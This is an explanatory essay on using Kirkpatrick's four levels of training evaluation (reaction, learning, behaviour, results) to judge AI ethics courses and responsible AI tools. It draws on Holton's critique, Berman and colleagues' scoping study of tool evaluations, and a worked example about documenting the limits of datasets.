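# Kirkpatrick's four levels as a way to evaluate AI ethics training and tools

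## The four levels and what AI ethics training and tools are meant to change

The Kirkpatrick model is a scheme for evaluating workplace training. It sorts the evidence about a course into four levels: reaction (what the participants thought of it), learning (what they learned from it), behaviour (what they do differently in their jobs afterwards) and results (what changes for the organisation because they work differently). Donald Kirkpatrick, an American teacher of management, popularised the scheme in 1959 and 1960, and training departments still use it.

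Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now send their engineers on ethics courses and give them checklists, documentation templates and testing software. They hope the resulting systems will be fairer and easier to understand, and will handle personal data more carefully. This work is usually called responsible AI (RAI). It is aimed mainly at practitioners, meaning anyone who builds AI products for a living, including designers and product managers. Companies that pay for these courses and tools will want to know whether they change anything. Kirkpatrick's four levels, a scheme that began with courses for factory foremen, could help them find out.

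### Where the levels came from

Kirkpatrick joined the Management Institute of the University of Wisconsin in 1949 and taught short courses to supervisors and managers. His 1954 doctoral dissertation was about how to tell whether such courses worked. Kirkpatrick Partners still sells it as *Evaluating Human Relations Programs for Industrial Foremen and Supervisors*.

Two years later, Kirkpatrick (1956) published the four-part scheme in *How To Start An Objective Evaluation Of Your Training Program*, crediting the "hierarchy of steps" to the psychologist Raymond Katzell. The evaluator first finds out how the trainees feel about the programme, then how much they learned, how their behaviour on the job changed, and what that change did to objective measures such as production, staff turnover, absenteeism and waste. Later accounts differ on how much Kirkpatrick owed to Katzell. His son and daughter-in-law,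 Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, in *Newly Discovered Article from 1956 Reveals a Four Levels Surprise*, report that he could not recall where the four words for the levels came from, and they treat Katzell as a possible inspiration. In her foreword to *Building a Culture of Evaluation* (Alzate, 2026), the daughter-in-law states more firmly that he "adapted the work of Raymond Katzell".

In 1959 Robert Craig, who edited the journal of the American trainers' association, asked Kirkpatrick for an article on evaluation. Kirkpatrick offered four, one for each step, and they ran from November 1959 to February 1960. He called them steps throughout, but during the 1960s readers began to number them, call them levels and speak of "the Kirkpatrick Model". He heard of this only in the early 1970s. His first book on the subject, *Evaluating Training Programs: The Four Levels*, came out in 1994. In *Don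 Kirkpatrick*, an interview with the trade magazine Chief Learning Officer, he said someone had pointed out to him that people kept quoting the articles but could no longer find them.

### What each level records

One of Kirkpatrick's own cases can illustrate all four levels. In *Evaluating In-House Training Programs*, Kirkpatrick (1978) imagined a company that loses too many of its new employees. Management suspects that the supervisors receive and instruct newcomers badly, so in April it sends the supervisors to a course on doing both better.

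Level 1, reaction, is what the supervisors thought of the course. Trainers usually measure it with an anonymous comment sheet on which the supervisors rate the subject, the leader and the facilities before leaving the room. Kirkpatrick took these sheets seriously, partly because jobs at his institute depended on returning customers. But he had warned in 1956 that a good score lets a trainer say only "I gave them a program they liked."

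Level 2, learning, is the knowledge, skill or attitude that the supervisors gained, which the evaluator measures by testing them before and after the course. Kirkpatrick did the calculation for ten trainees whose average score rose from 80 to 88. Individual gains ranged from 1 to 18 points, with a standard deviation of 5.3. He divided this by the square root of nine (the number of trainees less one) to get a standard error of 1.8. Dividing the mean gain of 8 by 1.8 gives a *t* of 4.4. If the course had made no difference, a value that large would occur less than once in a hundred times. He concluded that the course was "very effective".

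That was too strong, because the ten were not compared with untrained colleagues, and a rise in test scores shows only that people gave better answers on paper. He also wrongly held that a smaller probability meant a more effective course. The probability shrinks as more people take the test, even if each of them gains no more than before. By 1978 he was recommending a control group where practical, made up of people who take both tests but skip the training. For courses that teach a skill, he also recommended a practical test instead of a written one.

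Level 3, behaviour, is what the supervisors do differently with new employees after the course. They might, for example, set aside a newcomer's first morning instead of just pointing to a desk. The evaluator has to assess this at work rather than in the classroom. Kirkpatrick advised asking the supervisors and their bosses, peers and subordinates, both before the course and some months after it.

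Level 4, results, covers what changes because the supervisors behave differently, in this case fewer departures. In Kirkpatrick's figures, monthly turnover was between 5 and 7 per cent from January to April and fell to 1 or 2 per cent from May to August. He ruled out the season as the cause because turnover had stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout the same months of the previous year. However, a slack local job market or a pay rise could have caused the drop. Evaluators call such rival explanations confounders. Kirkpatrick thought that they often make proof impossible at this level, and that trainers must frequently settle for evidence that the desired results came about.

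Kirkpatrick Partners, the company that markets the scheme, has since changed the official wording slightly. *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2018) adds confidence and commitment to what participants should acquire at Level 2. It also defines results as outcomes of the training together with a "support and accountability package", meaning whatever managers do afterwards to back up the course, so a good Level 4 figure can no longer be credited to the course alone.

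Kirkpatrick also expected evaluators to take the levels in order. In the interview with Chief Learning Officer, he recalled a caller from Microsoft who had measured the first two levels and wanted to skip to the fourth. He told her no, "because you don't know where the results came from." He described evidence at all four levels as a chain, though critics doubt that one level leads so neatly to the next.

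### Transfer

Transfer, the link between the second level and the third, is the use on the job of what someone learned in training. Work psychologists usually also require that this use last. Kirkpatrick (1960), in *Techniques For Evaluating Training Programs*, described how he first noticed that transfer can fail. In 1949 he attended a week-long course on human relations where Herman, a foreman from a Milwaukee company, answered every question correctly. Kirkpatrick thought he would like to work for Herman. Kirkpatrick's cousin, who did work for him, said that Herman might know all the principles but certainly did not practise them, and had little regard for the feelings or ideas of the people under him.

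Herman would have scored near the top on a test at the end of that week. To explain cases like his, Kirkpatrick borrowed five conditions for a change in job behaviour from Robert Katz, a professor at Dartmouth. The person must want to improve, recognise his own weaknesses, work in a permissive climate, have help from someone interested and skilled, and get an opportunity to try out the new ideas. The last three conditions depend on the trainee's workplace, which the trainer does not run. Kirkpatrick once asked a class of supervisors what their bosses would say when they returned. One answer was that the boss would say the work had piled up, he hoped they had had a good time, and they should now get on with it.

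An engineer can be in Herman's position too. She may be able to explain in a seminar how a model comes to treat two groups of customers differently, and still release a model without checking for this, because the deadline is Friday and nobody has asked her to check.

### Training and tools for responsible AI

*RAI Training*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists three AI ethics courses that are open to outsiders. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs a three-day course on the ethics of developing and deploying AI. The University of Technology Sydney designed a short course for business executives, *Ethical AI: from Principles to Practice*. The University of Helsinki offers *The Ethics of AI* free online to anyone. A company can also commission its own programme, tailored to particular roles, with case studies and instruction on how its staff should handle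 ethical problems.

CSIRO hopes that employees will think critically about how their systems may affect people and make responsible choices while building or using them, which would be a change in behaviour. But the two benefits it lists for training, greater awareness and greater skill, are both learning in Kirkpatrick's terms, which CSIRO does not use. CSIRO also acknowledges that a course has limited time and may cover only some of the principles, regulations and methods that a practitioner needs.

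*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) defines RAI tools as interventions that help practitioners and others address ethical issues while they develop and deploy AI. These tools fall between statements of principle, which are too general to apply directly, and mathematical definitions of fairness, which take a good deal of expertise to use. The researchers collected 243 candidates, kept the 145 that met their definition, and selected 27 for close study. The 27 included ten software toolkits, six documents that make a system more transparent, five workshop guides or playbooks, and three procedures for third-party review. Because the researchers chose the 27 for variety, the counts give an idea of the range of tools but don't measure what companies actually use.

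Software toolkits mostly test a model that already exists. Fairlearn, an open-source package that began at Microsoft, compares how often a model is wrong for different groups of people. It is meant to get data scientists to make this comparison before release and act on a large gap. Checklists and workshop guides are used earlier. Microsoft's AI fairness checklist prompts a team to discuss possible harms at set stages of a project, so that raising them does not depend on one worried colleague. In Judgment Call, a card game from the same company, members of a product team write imaginary reviews of their product from the standpoint of people it affects, which brings out objections while the design can still change.

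The makers of a dataset or model use documentation templates to record what the next user needs to know. Datasheets for Datasets, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes a template for data, and model cards, which came out of Google, cover trained models. Third-party audits put outside pressure on developers. In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Developers are supposed to respond by testing for such gaps themselves.

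### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

Berman and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a tool can work. Usability is how easily the intended users can use the tool. Efficacy is whether it produces the desired outcome under ideal or laboratory conditions. Effectiveness is whether it causes that outcome in a real setting, such as a particular technology company. A tool can be easy to use and still change nothing, yet most published evaluations of responsible AI tools focus mainly on usability.

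The same laboratory session can be good evidence of a toolkit's usability but poor evidence of its effectiveness. Berman and colleagues imagine participants who follow a tutorial and explore a dataset with a software toolkit. If the computer and data resemble those at work, success in the session is a fair sign that practitioners will be able to use the toolkit in their jobs. It is a much weaker sign that the toolkit will be effective, because each participant works alone in the session but at work builds systems with many others, some of whom may not care about the toolkit's results.

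Kirkpatrick's levels classify evidence by what the evaluator observed. To judge whether a tool is effective, she must also consider where she observed it and whether the tool caused it. A count of completed checklists in a working team would be a Level 3 observation, because it concerns what people do in their jobs. It is evidence that the tool is effective only if she can rule out other reasons for completing the checklists, most obviously an order from the head of department.

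### A form for every dataset

Berman and colleagues illustrate effectiveness with dataset documentation, an example simple enough to follow through all four levels. A firm might train its data teams to record the limits of each dataset on a standard form, so that later users do not misuse the data. On the form, the teams state where the data came from, who or what is missing, how it was labelled, and which uses to avoid.

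One of the firm's datasets might hold the repayment records of people who got loans from a bank, but nothing about the people the bank turned down. A year later, another team finds the dataset and wants to use it to train a model that will judge every new applicant. The data is misleading for that purpose because it leaves out the applicants the bank thought were risky. The team that assembled the dataset knew this. If the ethics training works, that team has put a warning on the form, and the second team reads it and looks for other data or changes its plan.

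Several different results could be taken as success. Trainees might rate the workshop highly (Level 1). They might find more of the flaws in a practice dataset than before (Level 2). Six months later, real datasets might carry forms that state their actual limits (Level 3). Fewer projects might use data for purposes it cannot support (Level 4). This sorting applies Kirkpatrick's definitions to a case he never considered, and Berman and colleagues do not use his levels.

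Each observation can also mislead. The forms may be complete but full of stock phrases. Staff may fill them in only because the firm's storage system rejects a dataset without one, so they would have done it without the training. A careful form does not help if the second team, which did not attend the workshop, never opens it. Misuse may fall only because a risky project ended. It may also be hard to count. Berman and colleagues caution that many aims of responsible AI have no accepted measure yet. Which observations, alone or together, would show that the training had worked?

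## The case for using the four levels as a template

Supporters of the four levels would advise the firm to gather all four kinds of observation and set them side by side. They use the levels as a template, a fixed set of headings under which the evaluator either enters evidence or leaves a visible blank.

One reason to use Kirkpatrick's levels is that people already know them. Peck, in *The Kirkpatrick Model*, cites a 2025 survey by ATD, the American trainers' association, in which 71 per cent of 222 organisations used the levels to evaluate learning. A company's training department has probably organised its evidence this way for years, so an ethics team that does the same can present its findings without first explaining the framework. FitzGerald and Rucks (2026), who evaluate a training programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, found that the levels gave them "a shared language"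 with the people who run it.

But organisations can know the levels well and still measure very little. *An Introduction to The New World Kirkpatrick® Model* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2022) gives figures from 2009 showing that organisations measured reaction for about 78 per cent of training events, but behaviour for only 25 per cent and results for 15 per cent. More recent surveys show similar habits. ATD's *The Future of Evaluating Learning and Measuring Impact* lists participants' reactions and completion records as the measures that organisations use most. According to LTEN's *Rethinking Learning Evaluation What the Data Really Shows*, the most common way to measure how training affects people's work is to survey the learners. LTEN, an association of trainers in the life sciences, calls this "a tool totally unsuited to the task".

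Supporters can argue that the template is useful because it makes this poor record easy to see. Sorting evaluations in responsible AI by level would expose a similar gap, given the emphasis on usability that Berman and colleagues found. A user's opinion that a toolkit is easy to work with belongs under reaction, and success in a practice task belongs roughly under learning. The behaviour and results levels would stay mostly empty. A manager would notice that in seconds, but might well miss it in a stack of favourable user studies. Noticing the gap doesn't guarantee action, though, since training departments have seen the same two levels left mostly empty for decades.

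The levels also let a company compare interventions that have little in common. Rucks, Wingate and colleagues, in *Leveraging the Kirkpatrick four-level model to evaluate evaluation capacity building work*, believe the model suits "any intervention designed to influence what people know or do". Suppose a company must choose between a three-day course, a workshop guide and a software toolkit. Satisfaction scores will not help much, because people judge a lecturer and a piece of software by different standards. At Level 3, the company can compare the share of releases in which the team first checked the model's error rates for different groups of people. This works only if the company measures that share the same way for all three. If it interviews the people who took the course but reads the toolkit's usage logs, it will have Level 3 evidence on both but will not be able to rank them.

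A tool can also change behaviour without teaching anyone anything. If the release software runs the comparison automatically, the evaluator will have a lot to record under behaviour but nothing under learning. This isn't a problem if the levels serve only as headings, but it counts against the idea that each level produces the next. The human-resources scholar Elwood Holton has objected that the levels classify outcomes without explaining what causes them.

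### Planning backwards from results

In his original articles, Kirkpatrick explained to trainers how to measure a course. His son James and daughter-in-law Wendy also used the levels to plan one. In their revision, the New World Kirkpatrick Model, the planner starts with the result the organisation wants and asks what people would have to do at work to achieve it. After that, the planner asks what they need to learn and what training would teach it. James and Wendy Kirkpatrick think evaluators who start with reaction seldom get as far as results.

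TrainingZone, a British website for trainers, gives the example of a company that wants to raise customer satisfaction by 10 per cent. The planner asks managers which behaviours would raise the score most if staff performed them consistently. The managers might say that staff should answer every inquiry within one business day, or correct a pricing error within two business hours of finding it. In the revised model, critical behaviours are the few specific actions like these that will do most to achieve the desired result.

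Courses on AI ethics could use this discipline. CSIRO hopes for critical thinking about a system's effects, but an aim like that doesn't specify any behavior an observer could look for. The firm with the loan data could set the narrower aim that, before sharing a dataset, the team that assembled it writes down which groups of people are missing from it and which uses that rules out. Anyone with the form and some knowledge of the data can check whether the team did so.

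Results may take months or years to appear, so Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick tell planners to watch leading indicators, which are short-term measurements that suggest the critical behaviours are on course to produce the result. Their examples include sales volume and customer satisfaction. For the loan data, a leading indicator might be the share of new projects whose teams open the form before choosing a dataset. Leading indicators don't guarantee the result, and Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick point out that a company with excellent customer satisfaction can still go out of business.

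Their definition of a Level 4 result suits ethics training badly. They hold that every organisation has just one, the thing it exists to deliver, and that for a company this means supplying its product or service profitably. By that test, fewer unsuitable uses of data and fairer models would be leading indicators of profit. Yet a lender's model can turn away good applicants from a group the lender has rarely served, at no visible cost to the firm that built it. Fairness could then worsen while profit improved. The current wording, in Kirkpatrick Partners' *The Kirkpatrick Model*, is looser. It refers to "targeted organizational outcomes" and lets the main stakeholders agree in advance what will count as success. An AI company that wants to use the levels for ethics needs this looser version so that it can name less misuse of data as the result.

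The revised model puts required drivers between the critical behaviours and the result. These are workplace arrangements that reinforce, encourage, reward and monitor the behaviours. Kirkpatrick Partners' *Required Drivers* (2018) divides them into support (such as refresher courses, job aids, coaching, recognition and performance pay) and accountability (such as observation, work reviews and dashboards). Some of these resemble Katz's conditions for changed behaviour, but the revision makes them part of the plan, so somebody has to supply them.

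At the firm with the loan data, a job aid could be a well-completed form for the teams to imitate. An experienced colleague could go through each team's first few forms, and a reviewer could send back any that contained only stock phrases. The firm would have to choose its rewards carefully, because paying a bonus for each completed form would probably lead teams to submit many forms with little information in them.

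Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick claim that organisations with support and accountability systems can expect people to apply as much as 85 per cent of what they learn, against about 15 per cent in organisations that rely mainly on training events. They take these figures from a 2006 book by R. Brinkerhoff and do not explain how they were measured. Companies that coach their staff and review their work probably differ from other companies in many other ways, so even if the gap is real, support and accountability would not explain all of it.

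The drivers are more useful for working out why a course failed. TrainingZone advises that if trainees can demonstrate the critical behaviour but do not perform it on the job, the problem lies in the work environment rather than the training. The firm could test for this by asking a data team to document a practice dataset. If the team writes good forms in the exercise but poor ones at work, a second workshop would not help. The test would identify cases like that of the engineer with the Friday deadline.

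Treated as a rule, though, it is slightly too favorable to trainers. Level 2 now includes commitment, so a trainee who can do the work but never intended to do it has not fully learned what the course was meant to teach.

The latest revision, by Alzate in 2026, goes further in the same direction by adding what Kirkpatrick Partners calls the performance environment, meaning the conditions at work that help or block a change in behaviour. It also widens the definitions to cover programmes other than training. Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New Kirkpatrick Model* gives the example of a safety initiative that makes workers more aware of danger while their production quotas discourage them from complying. It advises organisations to treat the levels as signals rather than a checklist, and to ask whether managers and incentives supported the change in behaviour if it stalls.

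This version fits RAI tools better than the original did, since a checklist or toolkit may come without a course. It is also harder to prove wrong, because a programme's designers can blame the environment whenever the programme fails. Kirkpatrick Partners sells certificates in the model, so it has an interest in a version that explains every outcome.

### How neighbouring fields have used the levels

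Security awareness training resembles AI ethics training in that employees who know the rule often break it. In *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs*, Jayatilaka, Beu and colleagues (2021) sorted the measures that organisations use for such training into Kirkpatrick's first three levels. They drew on published research and on interviews with the security awareness team of one large Australian financial institution. Surveys straight after the training measure reaction, and repeated surveys of security knowledge measure learning. Most of the article concerns the third level, behaviour.

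Many of the behaviour measures do not rely on self-reports. Companies send staff imitation phishing emails and count the clicks, inspect offices for unlocked computers, and check how many lost devices were encrypted. Some compare departments that have a "security champion", a colleague who promotes safe habits, with departments that do not. An organisation can evidently collect Level 3 data routinely, at least where the behaviour is simple and a machine or a passer-by can record it. The article catalogues measures but reports no results from them, so it does not establish that any programme worked.

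The review by Jayatilaka and colleagues also puts some measures under odd headings. It counts training completion as behaviour, although people can finish a course without using what it taught. It also counts people's stated willingness to recommend the training as behaviour, which Kirkpatrick would have called reaction. Jayatilaka and colleagues concede that such intentions are a poor guide to what people do, and suggest counting the colleagues who attend because someone recommended the training. Some of their other behaviour measures come close to measuring results, for which the review has no heading. One is the number of times staff accidentally email sensitive data to the wrong person, which is the harm the training should prevent.

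Required behavior can mislead an evaluator here, as it can with the dataset forms. The interviewees pointed out that password strength is weak evidence about training if the computer system already requires strong passwords. The article also suggests combining the chosen measures into a single weighted score, because senior executives have little time. This would undo the main benefit of a template, since an executive who saw only the score could not tell if it left out results.

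Engineering ethics is closer in subject to AI ethics. Fu (2023), in *To Construct the Curriculum Effect Evaluation System of Engineering Ethics Education*, proposes indicators for university courses at all four levels. She argues that the levels suit these courses because students, like employees in company training, are supposed to put what they learn into practice at work. She has not yet collected any data with these indicators.

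She would measure reaction by asking students whether the course is necessary and whether they like its form. For learning, she relies on questionnaires and the final examination. She notes that many evaluations stop there, so she proposes to judge behaviour with simulated cases. Students would analyse an ethical dilemma, and markers would score their answers with an existing rubric, the Pittsburgh-Mines Engineering Ethics Assessment. For results, she outlines plans to survey graduates about their conduct at work, have employers and colleagues rate them, and collect statistics on engineering accidents. She leaves these for the future, partly because they would take years and partly because nobody can know in advance where the students will work.

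Fu places most of these measures one level too high. A student who reasons well about a simulated dilemma has shown what she can do in a classroom, which is learning. Peck, who sells software for simulated conversations and might like to claim more for it, likewise treats scores from practice sessions as Level 2 evidence until someone looks at real conversations with customers. Fu counts graduates' conduct at work, such as whether they follow professional codes, as results, but in Kirkpatrick's sense it is behaviour. Only the accident statistics are clearly results. An evaluator could therefore complete Fu's first three levels, including behaviour, without anyone observing an engineer at work.

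The longest-running of these uses is at EvaluATE, a centre at Western Michigan University that teaches evaluation. The US National Science Foundation funds about 400 projects to improve the education of technicians, mostly at community colleges, and requires each one to evaluate its work. EvaluATE helps them do this through webinars, workshops, written guides and, since 2019, individual coaching. Rucks and colleagues, who include EvaluATE's staff and its outside evaluators, have used the four levels to evaluate the centre since 2012.

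The version of the four levels used to evaluate EvaluATE adds a level before the first, covering how well EvaluATE carries out its activities and whom it reaches, because attendance is optional. A company with an optional ethics toolkit would need the same addition. If twenty engineers opened the toolkit and rated it highly, their ratings would give no information about the two thousand who never opened it.

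EvaluATE's evaluation nominally covered all four levels, but all of its evidence came from participants' survey answers. *Strategies for Effective Evaluation Reporting* (Wingate and Becho, 2017) shows what it measured at each level between 2012 and 2016. For learning, participants estimated how much they had learned. For behaviour, they said whether they intended to use what they had learned and, in a later survey, how far it had prompted them to act. For impact, EvaluATE's name for results, they rated and described how much their evaluations had improved. People who enjoyed a webinar may be generous in all their answers, so the four levels could agree even if participants' evaluations had not improved.

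Wingate, Robertson and colleagues later looked for evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion of EvaluATE, and turned to the evaluation plans in projects' funding proposals. Every project writes its plan at the same stage, and to write a sound one, the team has to understand methods and budgets and think evaluation is worth the effort. The researchers drew a random sample from 877 proposals funded between 2004 and 2017 and obtained 169, the last 34 through freedom-of-information requests. Independent raters then scored the plans for six essential elements. The plans improved over the period, with a noticeable difference after EvaluATE's kind of support became part of the programme.

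This is much better evidence of behaviour, because people produced the work for their own reasons. It does not establish the cause, since much else can change in fourteen years, including what a funder asks for. The researchers have since begun to study the effect of new proposal guidelines. A good plan may also lead to a poor evaluation.

The levels influenced at least one decision at EvaluATE. In their findings on learning and application, FitzGerald and Rucks report that people used short tools, such as a planning checklist, to write proposals and prepare for outside reviews. EvaluATE then spent more of its money on short resources like these. *Building Evaluation Capability in the Public Health Workforce*, which covers another set of evaluation workshops, reports findings at the first three levels but not at the fourth, results.

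None of these programmes taught people to build AI systems responsibly, so the case for using the levels in AI ethics training is extrapolated from other fields. Some of the programmes are easier to extrapolate from than others. A computer can record a click on a bad link, but an expert has to judge whether a dataset form is any good. The rated evaluation plans are the closest precedent for that kind of expert judgement.

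### The levels applied to dataset documentation

*ATE Evaluation*, a handout from an EvaluATE webinar (Balsamo, Martens and Wingate, 2012), matches each level with a question and the usual sources of data. The questions are easy to adapt for a firm that trains its data teams to record the limits of each dataset. The measures here are illustrations, and no firm is known to have tried them as a set.

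| Level | Question | Good measure | Weak measure often used in its place | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Did the data teams find the workshop relevant to their own datasets? | Ratings of relevance, with the obstacles that trainees expect at work | Overall satisfaction with the day | Training department |
| 2. Learning | Can they find and describe a dataset's limits? | Planted flaws found in an unfamiliar practice dataset, before and after the workshop, compared with colleagues still waiting to attend | Trainees' own estimates of how much they learned | Training department |
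| 3. Behaviour | Do they record the actual limits of the datasets they share? | Expert ratings of a random sample of real forms from before and after, by raters who do not know which are which | Share of datasets with a completed form, or trainees' stated intention to complete one | The team that runs the data store, for the forms; the data teams, for the knowledge needed to judge them |
| 4. Results | Do fewer projects use data for purposes it cannot support? | Share of a random sample of projects in which an independent reviewer finds an unsuitable use, before and after | Staff opinion that documentation has improved, or the number of reported incidents | Product teams and auditors; other firms, if the data has left the company |

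Kirkpatrick Partners considers relevance the most informative thing to ask about at Level 1, since people will not apply training that has no bearing on their work. The weak measures are popular mainly because they are easy to collect. A survey can produce all of them except the counts of forms and incidents, which a computer can supply. Incident counts can also mislead, because they may rise after good training as people who have learned to recognise misuse report more of it.

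Kirkpatrick Partners warns against waiting 90 days before looking at behaviour, because by then the organisation may have lost its chance to correct the programme. The firm can follow this advice for the forms, which teams write whenever they share a dataset, but not for misuse, since another team may not use the loan data until a year later.

No row covers whether the second team reads the form. This is a leading indicator of the result, not Level 3 in the usual sense, because that team had no training. The firm could track it through the data store's records of who opened which form. Without that figure, the firm might find that the forms had improved but misuse had not fallen, and not know why.

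The training department has everything it needs for the first two rows. For the third, it must ask the people who run the data store, and for the fourth, it must persuade product teams to let a reviewer look for their mistakes. Kirkpatrick Partners says most indicators of results already exist somewhere in the organisation, and the evaluator need only find them and ask for access. That is often true of sales or staff turnover, which a company tracks anyway. But a company has no such reason to count the models its teams have trained on unsuitable data, so the evaluator would probably have to pay someone to find them.

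## The case for testing each causal step instead of using levels

A firm could complete every row of that table and still not know why misuse of its data had fallen. Suppose it appoints a new head of data the same month as the workshop. She tells the teams she will read their forms herself, and she buys a better dataset on loan applicants. The workshop gets good ratings, test scores rise, the forms improve and fewer projects use unsuitable data. The firm has favourable evidence at all four levels, yet the workshop may have done little to improve the forms or reduce misuse. Critics of the levels would ask the firm to list the causal steps by which it expects the workshop to reduce misuse, and to test each one against other explanations.

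### Holton's critique and Kirkpatrick's reply

Elwood Holton, a scholar of human resource development at Louisiana State University, made the best-known version of this criticism in *The Flawed Four-Level Evaluation Model* (1996). He argued that the levels are only a "taxonomy of outcomes", a way of classifying what may follow from training. An evaluation model, as he used the term, has to specify the right outcomes and state which cause which. It also has to account for intervening variables, such as motivation to learn or workplace conditions, which affect whether one outcome leads to another.

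A firm that doesn't test each causal step may order a better workshop when the obstacle is a manager who doesn't give staff time to fill in forms.

In *A critical analysis of evaluation practice*, Bates (2004) argued that evaluators have an ethical duty to benefit the organisations that rely on them, and that they fall short of it if they report outcomes without finding out why the training worked or failed. He still credited Kirkpatrick with getting trainers to look at several outcomes, and with drawing attention to transfer by separating learning from behaviour.

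Kirkpatrick (1996) responded to Holton's article in the same journal. In *Invited reaction*, he wrote that on reading Holton's title he had not known "whether to laugh or cry". He pointed out that he had never called his framework a model, though people at companies such as Motorola and Intel had, and said he did not care what anyone called it as long as it helped. But he objected to Holton's claim that the framework met none of six criteria for a model, arguing that it did at least show how the levels related to one another.

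Kirkpatrick was still giving the first answer eight years later, when he recalled in an interview that his reaction to the word "taxonomy" was "So what?" (Stoel, 2004, *The Evaluation Heavyweight Match*). Jack Phillips, the consultant interviewed with him, attributed the academic criticism to jealousy.

Kirkpatrick's two answers are inconsistent. If the levels are only headings, Holton is right that they explain nothing, but that does no harm. Yet Kirkpatrick also claimed that the levels were related, meaning that one led to the next. Bates quotes a causal claim from his 1994 book, that "without learning, no change in behavior will occur". Kirkpatrick relied on the same idea when he told the caller from Microsoft not to skip to the fourth level.

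The Open University's *Current practices of evaluation* still presents the levels as linked steps, which course designers work through to build a "chain of evidence" from participants' reactions to the organisation's performance.

The company that now markets the levels rejects this reading. In Kirkpatrick Partners' *Training Can Only Prepare*, Wendy Kirkpatrick calls the belief that the levels are sequential the most damaging misconception she meets, and blames it partly on the order in which the four original articles appeared. Her account is hard to reconcile with her father-in-law's own words. Alzate, who owns the company, goes further, conceding that neither enjoying a course nor scoring well on its knowledge checks predicts performance. If Alzate is right, evidence from the first two levels cannot substitute for evidence from the third, which is a large part of what the critics argued.

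Egan, Kim and Ghosh revisit the dispute in *Assessing Training Outcomes From Levels to Learning Ecosystems*, a November 2025 editorial in the same journal. They trace the development of alternatives to the levels, including calculations of the financial return on training. They see promise in using AI to give evaluators continuous data, and call on the field to rethink how it evaluates training.

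Continuous data would help with part of Holton's problem. If software scored every dataset form on the day a team filed it, the firm would know when the forms began to improve. The workshop could not have caused an improvement that began before it. But the scores would not separate the workshop's effect from that of the new head of data, who arrived in the same month.

### Which uses of the levels survive

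Holton's argument means that a firm cannot infer one level from another. It cannot take high ratings as a sign that engineers have learned something, or good test scores as a sign that they now work differently. Nor can it treat four favourable findings as proof that the training caused the results, because a single outside cause can produce several of them at once, as the new head of data did.

The levels can still help with diagnosis, since comparing practice forms with real ones can show that a failure arose between the exercise and the job. But the evaluator still does not know whether the cause was the deadline, the manager or the team's indifference, and the levels do not list possible causes to check. Kirkpatrick Partners added the performance environment to the model, which partly answers Holton's objection, but naming it as a factor does not establish how much any part of it matters.

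Planning backwards from results is also worth keeping, provided that somebody tests the guesses behind the plan. Kirkpatrick told Stoel that Intel planned this way. Each step back, from results to behaviour and from behaviour to learning, rests on a guess about cause and effect. The levels prompt the question of what causes what, but the planner has to guess the answer. A planner who writes these guesses down has done half of what Holton wanted.

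The critique does not rule out using the levels to sort evidence, as Rucks and colleagues did at EvaluATE, because sorting does not depend on whether one level causes the next.

### Holton's own model

Holton proposed replacing the four levels with three outcomes: learning, individual performance and organisational performance. Participants' reactions are no longer an outcome in their own right. Each outcome depends on people's ability, motivation and environment. Personality and attitudes to the job affect these outcomes mainly through motivation.

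Holton and others then built a questionnaire to measure the conditions for transfer. It covered 16 factors, and Holton's 2005 revision of the model raised the number to 24. *A Revisit of Holton's HRD Evaluation and Research Model* (Mongkolsirikiet and Akaraborworn, 2019) lists them all. They include support from colleagues, opposition from supervisors, the opportunity to use what one has learned, and "personal capacity to transfer", roughly the time and energy to change how one works. The engineer with the Friday deadline would score badly on that last factor. Her answers would give the firm a reason to look at its schedules before booking another workshop.

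Holton had asked for a model that researchers could test, but by 2005 nobody had tested all of his own, because nobody had instruments to measure its parts. Mongkolsirikiet and Akaraborworn tried to develop an instrument for the revised version. They wrote 72 questions, put them to 679 front-line staff at three large Thai banks, and analysed which answers tended to go together. They found support for 15 factors in six broader groups. This kind of analysis can show whether the questions measure distinct things, but not whether any of those things causes people to use their training. They leave the causal links to later studies.

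Holton's model has two further drawbacks for a company that builds AI. It uses the same 24 factors for every course, and a firm with a dozen data teams has far too few teams to estimate the effects of that many. It also covers only the trainee and her employer, but whether the loan data is misused depends on a second team, possibly in another company, whose members took no course. A causal account written for one intervention can include that team.

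### What evaluations of responsible AI tools have measured

Berman and colleagues argue for such accounts in responsible AI, after examining how people currently evaluate responsible AI tools. They searched for tools between October and December 2022, starting from earlier reviews and then searching the ACM Digital Library of computing research. They rejected 98 of 243 candidates, including 35 mathematical techniques, 17 sets of principles or high-level guidelines, and 15 proposals that were ideas rather than tools. They found 37 publications about the 27 tools they finally selected, extracted the passages on evaluation, and grouped them by theme.

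Most of the evaluations were small and qualitative, and some publications used several methods. Nine publications reported workshops. Seven contained a worked example, in which the writers demonstrate the tool on a sample problem, and four contained an illustrative case study. Seven used a survey after some other activity, and three used only a survey. In three, participants thought aloud while they used the tool, and in another three the developers described their own experience of it. Others used interviews, focus groups or contextual inquiry, which means watching people do a task and asking them about it.

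A worked example or a developer's own account of a tool involves no independent user. It can show that the tool produces sensible output when an expert uses it, but it would not provide evidence for even the first of Kirkpatrick's levels, reaction.

Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed claims about effectiveness. One studied the "initial effectiveness" of a workshop guide in a classroom, and another studied effectiveness through a series of pilot workshops. A third asserted that a workshop guide would have an impact on society because it was effective in getting people to explore ethical questions. The fourth acknowledged that measures from user studies capture only part of what makes a project succeed. So two publications offered evidence, and both did so in settings that differ from a team's ordinary work.

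Berman and colleagues' counts cover only publications in English and exclude evaluations that companies kept private. There may be many private evaluations, since 15 of the 27 tools came from industry. The search is also four years old. The counts show what someone choosing among these tools could have learned from public sources at the end of 2022, but they do not establish that the tools were ineffective.

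### Why an easy tool may change nothing

Berman and colleagues identify four gaps between how evaluators assessed the tools and what the tools are for. The first is that evaluators emphasized usability over effectiveness. Ease of use is a doubtful aim for some tools. Several of the workshop guides and documentation templates are meant to interrupt a team and make it consider people it would otherwise overlook. Participants may find a session with one of these tools easy because it never made them reconsider anything. One publication in the sample also warned that people may rely too heavily on a tool that is easy to use.

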